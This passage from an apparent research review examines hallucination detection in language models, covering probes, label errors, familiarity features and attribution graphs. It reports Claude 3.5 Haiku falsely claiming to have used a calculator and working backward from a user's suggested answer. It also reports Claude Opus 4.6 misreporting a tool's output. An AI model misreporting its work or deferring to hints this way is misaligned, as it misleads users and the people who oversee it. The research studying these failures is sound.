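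Wrong labels also distort the measured score. Suppose that a test contains 30 fabricated and 70 sound entities, and that the labels wrongly mark 11 of the sound ones as fabricated, which is close to the rate in the Wikipedia test. A perfect detector would rank the 30 real fabrications above everything else, but it would have no reason to rank those 11 above the other 59. It would win all the comparisons involving the 30 and about half of those involving the 11. Its measured AUROC would be

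(30 + 0.5 × 11) / 41 ≈ 0.87

The probe with adapters scored 0.90, higher than this hypothetical perfect detector. Claude may have made fewer mistakes on the real answers, or those answers may have contained a larger share of fabrications. The probe may also have learned to predict some of Claude's mistakes. For example, if Claude tends to label true but obscure facts as fabricated, a probe trained on its labels will do the same, and these errors will count as correct in a test that uses Claude's labels.

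*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) provides evidence that label errors can bias scores in either direction. In its experiments on answers based on retrieved documents, randomly flipped labels made detectors look worse than they were, while labels produced by a language model made detectors based on language models look better. Wrong training labels also hurt detectors, especially those fine-tuned on the full training set.

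Obeso and colleagues tried a different annotator, Claude Opus 4, on 224 answers from Llama 3.1 8B, and the probe's AUROC rose from 0.910 to 0.923. The result therefore doesn't depend on one annotator, but both annotators come from the same company and may make many of the same mistakes.

### Later detectors

Later researchers changed the probe, the labels or the kind of text. Their scores can't be ranked because the researchers judged different units of text and used different models.

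Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network that can respond to combinations of values in the hidden state. They trained it on Obeso and colleagues' annotations, left the language model, Qwen2.5-7B, unchanged, and searched for the best layer to probe. The AUROC rose from 0.902 with a linear probe to 0.953 on LongFact, and from 0.834 to 0.922 on TriviaQA. On HealthBench the linear probe scored slightly higher, 0.965 compared with 0.955.

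Liang and Wang's 0.953 is not comparable with the 0.90 above, because they scored tokens rather than entities. Their reported accuracy also equals the AUROC to four decimal places for every probe on every test. The two measures would hardly ever match that closely, so at least one set of numbers is probably wrong. On an extended version of LongFact, the neural probe had an AUROC of 0.940 but found only 8% of the fabricated tokens at the cut-off used.

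In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used two probes on Google's Gemma 3 12B. One finds where each checkable entity starts and ends, and the other reads the hidden states across the entity and estimates whether it is fabricated. This delays the estimate until the entity is complete, but the detector no longer has to classify a name one token at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled about 5 million entities, checking each one twice with web search. If the two checks disagreed, Prasad and colleagues changed the label to "insufficient information".

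The probe that judges entities reached an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data. In live use, 85% of the entities it flagged were fabricated, but it caught only 56% of all fabrications. Part of the difference comes from the choice of cut-off, which AUROC does not reflect. The live test was also harder, since the probe relied on the boundaries the other probe found, and it ran on a version of Gemma that had been trained further.

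That further training was the main purpose of the project. When the probes flagged an entity, Gemma had to reconsider it and could correct or withdraw it, and other probes scored the attempt. The full system, which chose among 32 possible corrections each time, reduced fabrications by 58%. More than half of this reduction came from inserting the corrections into the answer, after which the model made fewer false claims. Even a detector that misses many errors can therefore be useful if the model can act on its warnings. However, Gemini judged both the training data and the final answers, so any systematic mistakes it made would affect both.

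In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) used a separate language model, instead of a probe, to detect errors in mathematical solutions. Their model, TokenHD, reads a finished solution and scores every token. They trained versions with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on solutions by GPT-4o-mini. Four other models marked the errors in the training data, and stronger models, GPT-5 and o3, marked those in the test data.

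The main measure was *F1*, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that the detector flags. A perfect score is 100. On incorrect solutions from four mathematics tests, the largest version of TokenHD scored 64 to 69 and the smallest 61 to 65. QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, scored 51 to 56 when Min and colleagues asked it to find the errors. The largest TokenHD flagged at most 5% of the tokens in correct solutions. These results measure how well a detector locates an error, which Obeso and colleagues' test on MATH did not.

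TokenHD transferred unevenly to other models and tasks. On one of the mathematics tests, its score fell from 65 for solutions by GPT-4o-mini to 41 for solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash. On two sets of programs by GPT-4o-mini, it scored 49 and 41. More varied training data raised the scores on programs to 74 and 70, but raised the score on Gemini's mathematics only to 42. A detector trained on one model's mistakes may therefore need new examples to recognize another's.

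In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tried to find the exact token where a fabrication begins, using hidden states from several layers of small models. Their best-performing classifiers also used the text after each token, so the method works only on finished answers. On SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), the AUROC was about 0.90. But only 2.4% of the tokens began a fabrication, and even the most precise classifier was right in 54% of the cases it flagged and found 23% of the starting points.

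### Supported is not the same as grounded

Gupta and Buscaldi also had one model judge text that another had written. Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, located the starting points of SmolLM2's fabrications better than SmolLM2 did. Gemma is the more capable model, so they also had SmolLM2 judge text from the larger Mistral 7B. With the best classifier for each model, SmolLM2 did slightly better than Mistral itself. This is weak evidence, because the test contained only 57 starting points, Gupta and Buscaldi ran it once, and Mistral did better with simpler classifiers. But it fits the much larger tests in which Obeso and colleagues' probes worked almost as well on other models' answers.

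When SmolLM2 reads Mistral's answer, its hidden states reflect only the text and what SmolLM2 learned in training, not how Mistral produced the answer. If a probe on those states does nearly as well as one on Mistral's own, most of the probe's success doesn't require access to the process that produced the answer. A probe on Mistral's hidden states might still pick up some traces of that process, since reading a sentence and writing it involve much the same computation, but a high score alone doesn't show that it has.

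The labels give the probe no reason to look for such traces either. They record only whether an entity agrees with the available evidence. An accurate fact-checker would label some earlier examples as follows:

| Segment | How the model produced it | Fact-checker's label |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo as the capital of Norway | recalled the fact (grounded) | supported |
| "Sweden" for Astrid Lindgren | guessed from her name (pattern-matched) | supported |
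| 8,012 visitors | added the numbers but slipped on a carry (grounded) | not supported |
| Halvorsen and Lund | made up a plausible reference (pattern-matched) | not supported |

A probe that reproduced these labels perfectly would fail to flag the lucky guess and would not distinguish the miscalculated total from the invented reference.

Training a probe to detect whether a segment is grounded or pattern-matched would require labels based on how the model produced it. Better fact-checking would not provide these labels, because a web search can't show how the model produced the text. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares automatic labels with human judgements of 900 answers to test whether the automatic labels measure what researchers intend. Human judgements can reveal an automatic checker's mistakes, but people can't see how the model produced a segment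 either.

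## Do these probes detect falsehood or only unfamiliarity?

Much of what these probes detect appears to be unfamiliarity. Models often fabricate details about people and things they barely know, so a probe that only detected unfamiliar subjects would still catch many false claims, but it would miss those about familiar subjects. A few results suggest that hidden states also carry some information about whether an answer is correct. Most of the evidence comes from short factual answers by small open models.

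### Errors with and without an association

Cheang and colleagues argue that a model can produce a fact and an error through much the same internal process. For example, a model can use the association between Obama and Chicago to complete a true sentence about his life or a false one about his birthplace, using its usual steps for recalling a fact both times. A probe that reads the hidden states therefore has little information for telling the two claims apart.

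Brenda Johnston is a different case, because the model has no stored facts about her. It may still complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", but her name contributes little to that answer, and a probe can pick up the weaker flow of information. Cheang and colleagues therefore sort answers into three classes, shown here with their sizes for Llama 3 8B:

| Class | Definition | Answers |
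|---|---|---|
| Factual association | Correct answer | 3,506 |
| *Associated hallucination* | Wrong answer that depends strongly on the subject | 1,406 |
| *Unassociated hallucination* | Wrong answer that depends little on the subject | 7,381 |

The prompts asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Cheang and colleagues left out places because a city, a state and a country can all be correct answers to the same question. The Chicago example therefore illustrates their argument but isn't part of their data.

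To sort the wrong answers, they ran each prompt twice, the second time blocking attention from the subject's tokens. They then measured how far the next-token probabilities had moved, using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = (P + Q) / 2

P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, and KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P(x) · ln(P(x) / M(x)) over all tokens x. The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and ln 2 (about 0.69) if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap.

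As a simplified example, suppose only two names are possible. If blocking changes their probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 0.19. If it changes them from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 0.007. Cheang and colleagues set the threshold at the average divergence for correct answers. They classify wrong answers above it as associated and other wrong answers as unassociated.

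### How detectors performed on each kind

Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers, and compared them with two simpler measures. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3 8B:

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the subject's last token | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
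| Hidden state of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views, in the last row, contain no information about what happened inside the model, yet they detect unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes do. On associated errors, page views do no better than guessing, and even the best probe is far from reliable. With a cut-off of 0.5, detection caught 87% of unassociated errors but also flagged 7.5% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and flagged 32% of correct answers.

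A single overall score can hide this weakness. For any one detector, the AUROC over all errors is the average of its AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors, so a detector that matched the best probe on both kinds would score

0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 ≈ 0.89

That is close to the scores that Obeso and colleagues' probes reached on long answers. A score of that size doesn't rule out the same weakness in their probes, though the similarity doesn't prove they have it.

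The mix of errors also depends on how well known the subject is. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by monthly page views:

| Subjects | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least viewed | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most viewed | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of all errors on the least-viewed subjects and 29% on the most-viewed ones. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, the errors a detector handles badly will be more common in use than in a test full of obscure names.

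Training a model to decline such questions has the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 others that it had got right. It then refused 82% of new prompts that led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it could answer correctly. Training it on associated errors instead raised its refusal rate for prompts that led to them to only 33%.

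### What the labelling test builds in

Part of this contrast follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined the classes. They acknowledge that blocking attention was bound to strongly affect associated errors, since they had used the same intervention to select those errors. They also corrupted the hidden states of the subject's tokens and of the last token, and associated errors again behaved like correct answers. This check is only partly independent of the labelling test, because the subject's hidden states affect the answer largely through the attention that the test blocks.

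The threshold also applies only to errors, so the correct answers include some that depend weakly on their subject and probably some lucky guesses. Every associated error depends on its subject more than the average correct answer does. A detector that measured only this dependence would therefore do well on unassociated errors and badly on associated ones.

The test may also select confident errors, because in the two-name example the confident prediction had further to move than the hesitant one. This would help explain why the answer's probability is useless for detecting these errors.

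An answer can depend on a person's name without drawing on knowledge about that person. For example, a model can guess a father's surname from his child's. However, Saynova and colleagues found that blocking attention hardly affected answers that relied on how a name sounds, so some errors based on such cues may have ended up in the unassociated class.

The low score on associated errors still holds despite these objections. Cheang and colleagues selected errors that depend heavily on a subject, which removed much of the difference in familiarity. The probe could still learn any other difference from 1,000 associated errors and 1,000 correct answers, but it reached only 0.69. If those hidden states contained a strong and simple signal of truth, the score should have been higher. However, the last-token probe used only the final layer, and more training data or hidden states from the answer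 itself might reveal more.

### Planting a false association

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested the attention-based idea that doesn't use labels. The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, a university, an employer and three other attributes, and trained small models on text about half of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute, and otherwise they chose it at random. A model could memorize the facts about each person, but at high ρ it could also learn that a certain surname usually goes with a certain city.

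Some detectors worked well when surnames carried no information. As surnames became more informative, with ρ rising to 0.9, the performance of linear probes and of measures based on probability or attention fell sharply. It also fell when Wang and colleagues trained an existing model, SmolLM2, in the same way. Training models to answer "I don't know" about unseen people also became less effective. Larger models, up to 1 billion parameters, did no better.

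Wang and colleagues controlled the association directly, so their evidence is better than a comparison of errors sorted afterwards. But it concerns a slightly different mistake. The surname cue works for people the model has never encountered, much like the heuristic recall that PRISM isolates, whereas the link to Chicago is specific to Obama.

They then looked for the effect in existing models, using SimpleQA. For each question, they divided the number of Wikipedia articles that mentioned both the names in the question and those in the model's answer by the number that mentioned either. GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models were more confident and consistent when this overlap was high. On the two smaller models, whose hidden states were accessible, every detector got worse as overlap increased, and most were barely better than guessing in the group with the highest overlap. Overlap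 is a rough measure of misleading association, since names also appear together when the facts linking them are true.

The role of fame is less clear. *DECK* (2026) sorts errors by consistency and confidence. The errors it calls "entrenched" were the largest group for popular subjects in all three models tested, while "confabulation" was the largest for rare ones. But the popular sample had only 45 errors, and it differed clearly from the baseline in just one model. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) compares pairs of scientists and finds fewer errors when the wrong candidate is the more famous of the two. So a model doesn't simply pick the more famous name, though a famous subject may give it more associations to misuse.

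### How a familiar name switches off refusal

Researchers have also found internal features that respond to familiarity and affect whether a model answers. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to report them, in Google's Gemma 2, using *sparse autoencoders*, which break hidden states down into features. The researchers counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across basketball players, films, songs and cities, some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, when the prompt described a Beatles song, a known-entity feature responded to "Yellow Submarine" and an unknown-entity feature responded to "Turquoise Submarine".

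These features influence the model's behaviour. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the smaller Gemma model refused to answer almost every question, even about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The unknown-entity feature also reduced attention to the subject's name in the parts of the model that retrieve facts. This fits the weak information flow that Cheang and colleagues saw in unassociated errors.

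Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when the prompt lacked the usual chat format. When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it declined to answer. The attribution graph showed that the chat format switches on a group of "can't answer" features, so refusal is the default. These features are strengthened by features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be on by default when a name appears.

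Michael Jordan's name activates features for known entities and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group and let the model reply "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin question, which made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. They also weakened these features in the Jordan question, which sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified".

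The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less widely known researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors.

In the Karpathy case, several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly. They inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model produced a plausible title. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the known-entity and known-answer features strongly enough, the model refused. Strengthening the same features in the Batson question made it invent an answer. Whether the model replied therefore seems to have depended on whether the name was familiar, even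 though the question required a specific fact about authorship.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal activity.

Other studies suggest that the gap between recognizing a name and knowing the facts is common. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that models in a Polish family recognize an entity long before they have reliable facts about it. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tests four models with questions about 3,000 invented subjects. How often the models made up an answer depended strongly on which relation the question asked about, and correlated at about 0.68 with how closely a simple linear formula captures that relation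 inside the model. The subjects were all equally unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity can't explain that variation.

### Associations that override the prompt

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) offers another account of errors driven by association. It describes a conflict between an associative pathway, which relies on words that often occur together, and a contextual pathway, which combines the details of the prompt. In one example, a user at a concert sees a bass and asks whether it is a fish, and the model answers yes. In another, the question is about Elon Ganor, but the model names Elon Musk because "Elon" and "tech" together activate a strong link to him.

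Their method first identifies the parts of the model that matter most to an answer. It then alters hidden states in the important layers and traces the effects back to particular words in the prompt. The result is a network of concepts for each layer, with a weight on every link. A score called *distributional semantics strength* summarizes the network:

DSS = total strength of the correct contextual links / total strength of all active links

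If the link from "bass" to the instrument had a strength of 2 and the link to the fish a strength of 6, the score would be 2/8, or 0.25. Following the score through the layers shows when the wrong meaning takes over. In one case in Qwen3, a "money" meaning began to compete with the correct "river" meaning at layer 15, and the error was settled by layer 28. Bhatia and colleagues call this last point the *commitment layer*.

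Across Bhatia and colleagues' tests, a model's average score had a correlation of −0.863 with its rate of hallucination. But computing the score requires already knowing the right interpretation, and a network in which the wrong links outweigh the right ones is likely to give a wrong answer almost by definition, so the correlation is less impressive than it looks. The method can help explain a known error, but it can't yet be used to check a claim whose truth is unknown. The researchers also caution that they haven't isolated the two pathways experimentally and that the division between them is a hypothesis.

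### Replies and better probes

Several later papers report that hidden states do reveal hallucinations. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports this for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on standard benchmarks. But a good overall score doesn't contradict Cheang and colleagues' argument unless the errors include enough false associations and the results list them separately.

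Hidden states can reveal more than the model's confidence does. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares questions about the height of the real Mount Cook and of an invented Mount Silverhorn. The model gave a specific height for each, and its next-token probabilities were almost as spread out for one as for the other. But when the researchers translated the differences between hidden states into words, they found specific facts for real subjects and only fragments of the names for invented ones. This method separates confident recall from confident invention, though again by detecting that the subject is unfamiliar.

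In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hidden states from the answer and then blocked attention from the key words of the question. The probe's prediction changed for some answers but stayed the same for others, even when the model read the answer without the question. The answers whose predictions changed were more often correct and involved more popular subjects than the rest. On obscure subjects, a probe therefore seems to use something in the answer itself, and not just how strongly the subject's name contributed to it.

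Luo and colleagues used this difference to build two better detectors. One combines two specialized probes according to which group an answer seems to belong to, and the other adjusts the attention from the answer to the question. With Llama 3 8B, the better of the two detectors raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94 on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, and from 0.70 to 0.79 on Natural Questions. They did not report separate results for associated errors, so the gains may come mainly from the easier kind of error.

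Simhi and colleagues studied a related problem, confident errors on questions the model can answer correctly. Existing methods for reducing hallucinations did disproportionately badly on these errors. A probe trained specifically on them did better, but only by 1% to 5%. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) also tests probes on confident answers, using questions about company finances. The errors in those answers often come from multi-step calculations, so the results provide little evidence about false associations between people and places.

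Comparing two answers to the same question rules out familiarity more directly, since the subject is equally familiar in both. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this for models that pass hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the models' written reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across different questions after controlling for each question's difficulty, but they could still help distinguish a correct attempt from an incorrect one at the same question. This suggests that the hidden states carry some information about correctness beyond difficulty or familiarity, at least in reasoning problems. An equivalent test for factual recall would check whether a probe scores "Honolulu" as sounder than "Chicago" when both complete the sentence about Obama's birth.

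## Can tracing the computation behind a claim show how it was produced?

Tracing can sometimes show how a model produced a claim. Researchers have traced one number in a model's written working to a real calculation and another to a hint in the user's question, although the model presented both as its own results. But a trace is better evidence that a step happened than that it didn't, and each trace explains only one token.

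A probe can detect information in a hidden state without showing whether the model uses it. An attribution graph, the method used in the "Austin" and "36 + 59" examples, instead traces information from the prompt to the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, describes such graphs as well suited to explaining a model's response to a particular prompt. Older methods mostly trace whole attention heads or MLP blocks, which are hard to interpret.

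### Building the graph

Individual neurons are hard to read because many respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute for a model's MLPs, called a *cross-layer transcoder*. It consists of features, only a few of which are active at any token. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

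f(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) · h(l))

m̂(l) = D(1 → l) · f(1) + … + D(l → l) · f(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state at layer l, f(l) lists how active each feature is, and m̂(l) is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output m(l). E and D are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalizes the difference between m̂(l) and m(l), as well as feature activity. The second penalty keeps most features inactive, which tends to make the active ones easier to interpret. Researchers then label a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

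The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at an average token. Its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the transcoder of a smaller, 18-layer model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the smaller model's MLPs with its transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of tests, which excluded the easiest predictions.

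A substitute that is so often wrong can't explain an answer by itself, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They add *error nodes*, which supply the difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's estimates. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, so that each token draws on earlier tokens as it did in the original run. The corrected model behaves identically to the original, but only on that input (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). Nobody can interpret the error nodes, which represent computation that the features missed.

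Fixing attention, along with some scaling factors, makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The link from feature s to feature t has the strength

A(s → t) = f(s) × w(s → t)

where f(s) is the activity of s and w(s → t) is the weight between them on this prompt. Adding up all the links into a feature gives its total input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say Austin" feature gets 6 × 0.5 = 3 from a Texas feature, 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "say a capital" feature and −0.5 from an error node. Its input is 4.5, and the Texas feature is the largest contributor. The researcher repeats this accounting backwards from one output token to the words of the prompt.

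Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers prune the graph, keeping the nodes and links that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. The default setting removes about 90% of the nodes, and the share of behaviour the graph explains falls by about 20%. The researchers then group related features by hand.

Researchers can mislabel a model's features. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature for "6 + 9" represented any sum ending in 5, because they had judged it by the text that followed. This kind of mistake matters when tracing how a claim was produced, because it makes evidence of what went into a calculation look like evidence of only its result.

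### How far to trust a graph

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of readable features. The *completeness score* is the share of the input to important nodes that does not come from error nodes. The stricter *replacement score* counts only paths from the prompt to the output that avoid error nodes. If a tenth of the input at each of three successive steps comes from error nodes, the completeness score is 0.9 but the replacement score is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

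Long chains therefore lose more to errors than short ones. On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A version with a separate transcoder for each layer scored almost the same for completeness, 0.78, but only 0.37 for replacement. The cross-layer design shortens chains by merging repeated steps, but this can hide interactions between features. When the model had to complete the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph did not show this interaction, which may also occur in the real model.

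A high score doesn't prove the original model works the same way as its substitute, so the researchers test a graph by suppressing features in the original model. They usually set a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activity, then check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Part of the agreement is automatic, because the procedure holds activity before a chosen layer at preset values, so effects up to that point have to match the graph's direct links. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

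In broader tests, Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. When they disturbed the corrected substitute and the original model in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over later layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a nearby effect than for a long chain of effects.

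### A square root, a guess and a hint

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare Claude 3.5 Haiku's written working with its internal computation. In a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that the model got its answer by finding the square root of 64, as the written working implied. The model may have memorized that 8 × 8 = 64, but the step still counts as grounded because it depends on both the number and the operation.

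Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly. It gave a value and wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had no access to one. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, and the model appears to have guessed.

Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting" in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used the word for statements made without regard for the truth. He distinguished it from lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. For a language model, the term can simply mean that nothing visible in the graph connects the stated value to the cosine of 23,423, without implying that the model has an attitude toward the truth.

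The guess may still have been informed. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model could have favoured certain digits because the cosine of a random angle is most often close to 1 or −1. About 29% of random angles have a cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9, compared with 10% if the values were evenly spread. A guess based on this would be slightly better than chance, but it would suit any other large angle equally well and would therefore be pattern-matched.

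In a third problem, the user asked the model to multiply the same cosine by 5, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the final answer 4. In the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing 4 by 5, with the 4 taken from the user's hint and the 5 from the question and the model's own working. Lindsey and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because the model worked backwards from the suggested answer to a step that would justify it.

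The researchers tested this account by suppressing features in the model, and the results supported it. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8, and suppressing those that linked 4/5 to 0.8 made a response beginning with 8 less likely.

The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, so a fact-checker who allowed for rounding would accept 0.8. But the model produced that number by calculating 4 ÷ 5, not by calculating the cosine, as its answer said. A number is therefore grounded only if the calculation that produced it is the one the text reports.

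### Changing the suggested answer

If the model took its answer from the hint, a different hint should change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues varied the number that the user suggested, and the model's steps on the cosine problem consistently ended at the new number. For example, a model working backwards from a hint of 3 would need a cosine of 0.6. They also added varying hints to the square-root problem. The model sometimes second-guessed itself, but it always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer.

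This check doesn't require the transcoder or access to the model's internals, so it independently supports the graphs. It shows that the answer depends on the hint, but not how. A model could also reach the suggested answer by inventing a cosine at random and then getting the multiplication wrong. The evidence that the model divided backward from the hint comes from the graph and the suppression tests.

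### What the three cases leave open

Lindsey and colleagues say that their cases are somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about each result before they started. Someone checking an ordinary answer may have no such guess and won't know which features to look for. Graphs also gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes.

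This makes a missing calculation hard to interpret. The second graph would have no cosine features if the model guessed, but also if it did a calculation that the transcoder failed to capture. In an extreme example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal. For the cosine, the false statement about a calculator is separate evidence that the model made up its answer, but a made-up number won't always come with such an obvious falsehood.

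An attribution graph also shows only active features, but a model may invent a claim because a feature was inactive. Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write, partly because features for familiar names had switched off the features for "can't answer". A standard graph of that answer would omit the inactive features. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, which requires some idea of what to compare.

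In the hint case, the graph shows the 4 passing from the user's message into the division, but not why the model attended to the hint. This is missing because the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original run and don't trace how the model computed them. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features related to flattering the user or using hints may have been involved, but they have no direct evidence.

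### Explaining attention

A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this gap. Attention consists of many *heads*, each of which scores how strongly the current token should draw on each earlier one. In its basic form, the score is

score = h(current)ᵀ · W · h(earlier)

where W is a set of weights belonging to the head. Since each hidden state is approximately a sum of features, multiplying out this expression gives every pair of features a share of the score. Kamath and colleagues also measured how much each head contributed to each link in a graph.

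In one of their examples, the question is when World War II ended, and the options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The earlier kind of graph showed only that Haiku answered "B" because it had attended to the "B" in the question. With the new method, the researchers found attention heads that attend more to tokens carrying a "correct answer" feature, which was active on 1945. They could shift the model's choice by weakening this feature on option B and adding it to another option. But error nodes hid much of how the feature arose, which is the step where the model would have recalled the date or guessed it.

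The method also revealed how a model can check a statement without first working out the answer. When asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, Haiku answered "Yes", but Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that it had calculated 23 first and then compared the two numbers. Instead, features for numbers separated by 5 matched the 5 in the question. Some heads responded to such a match and others to a mismatch. The same heads helped the model judge whether a banana is yellow, and replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in their input changed its answer from "Yes" to "No". The "Yes" about the sum can still be grounded, since it depends on the numbers, but we shouldn't assume that the model did the addition.

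The new method removes only part of the limitation. It explains the score a head gives one token, but the head's attention also depends on the other tokens' scores, and the researchers still have to look for important competing tokens by hand. They also replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders, so links through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for that prompt. Their case studies don't include the cosine problem, so they don't explain why Haiku used the hint.

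Researchers have since built similar tools for open models. In February 2026, the team behind *Llamascopium*, OpenMOSS's interpretability software, introduced *complete replacement models*, which substitute readable features for attention as well as for the MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the attention part, which separates behaviours otherwise spread across several heads. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announces a public tool that draws such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, including one for the Dallas question.

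Another approach is to simplify the model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that switches off most of a model's attention connections. Across ten graphs, explaining 90% of the attention effects in the retrained GPT-2 took about a sixteenth as many pairs of tokens as in the original. But the graph then explains the retrained model, which may not produce a claim the same way the original did.

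Progress in capturing the computation that transcoders miss has been more gradual. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four transcoder designs on the same 100 prompts. The best one beat a comparable design with separate transcoders for each layer by 0.04 on the replacement score and 0.008 on completeness. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues for a stricter standard, under which the replacement should explain the model's behaviour on its own and respond to changes as the original does. Its title calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise", which raises the question of how much the compute-intensive training of a transcoder adds.

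### A tool result in a larger model

Model size limits these methods less than it once did. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* includes transcoders for an open model with 35 billion parameters, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 applies attribution graphs to what was then one of the company's most capable models. An automated audit had found that Opus sometimes misreported a software tool's output when it was surprising. In one test, the tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model stated that the tool had returned 491.

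Features related to deception were active in some of the first results, so the researchers suspected that the model was misleading the user on purpose. The attribution graph suggested that the number came instead from an earlier calculation. Opus had worked out 491 while reading the problem, before it called the tool. When it wrote its report, one path drew on the tool's output and supported a number ending in 92, while a stronger path drew on the earlier calculation and supported one ending in 91.

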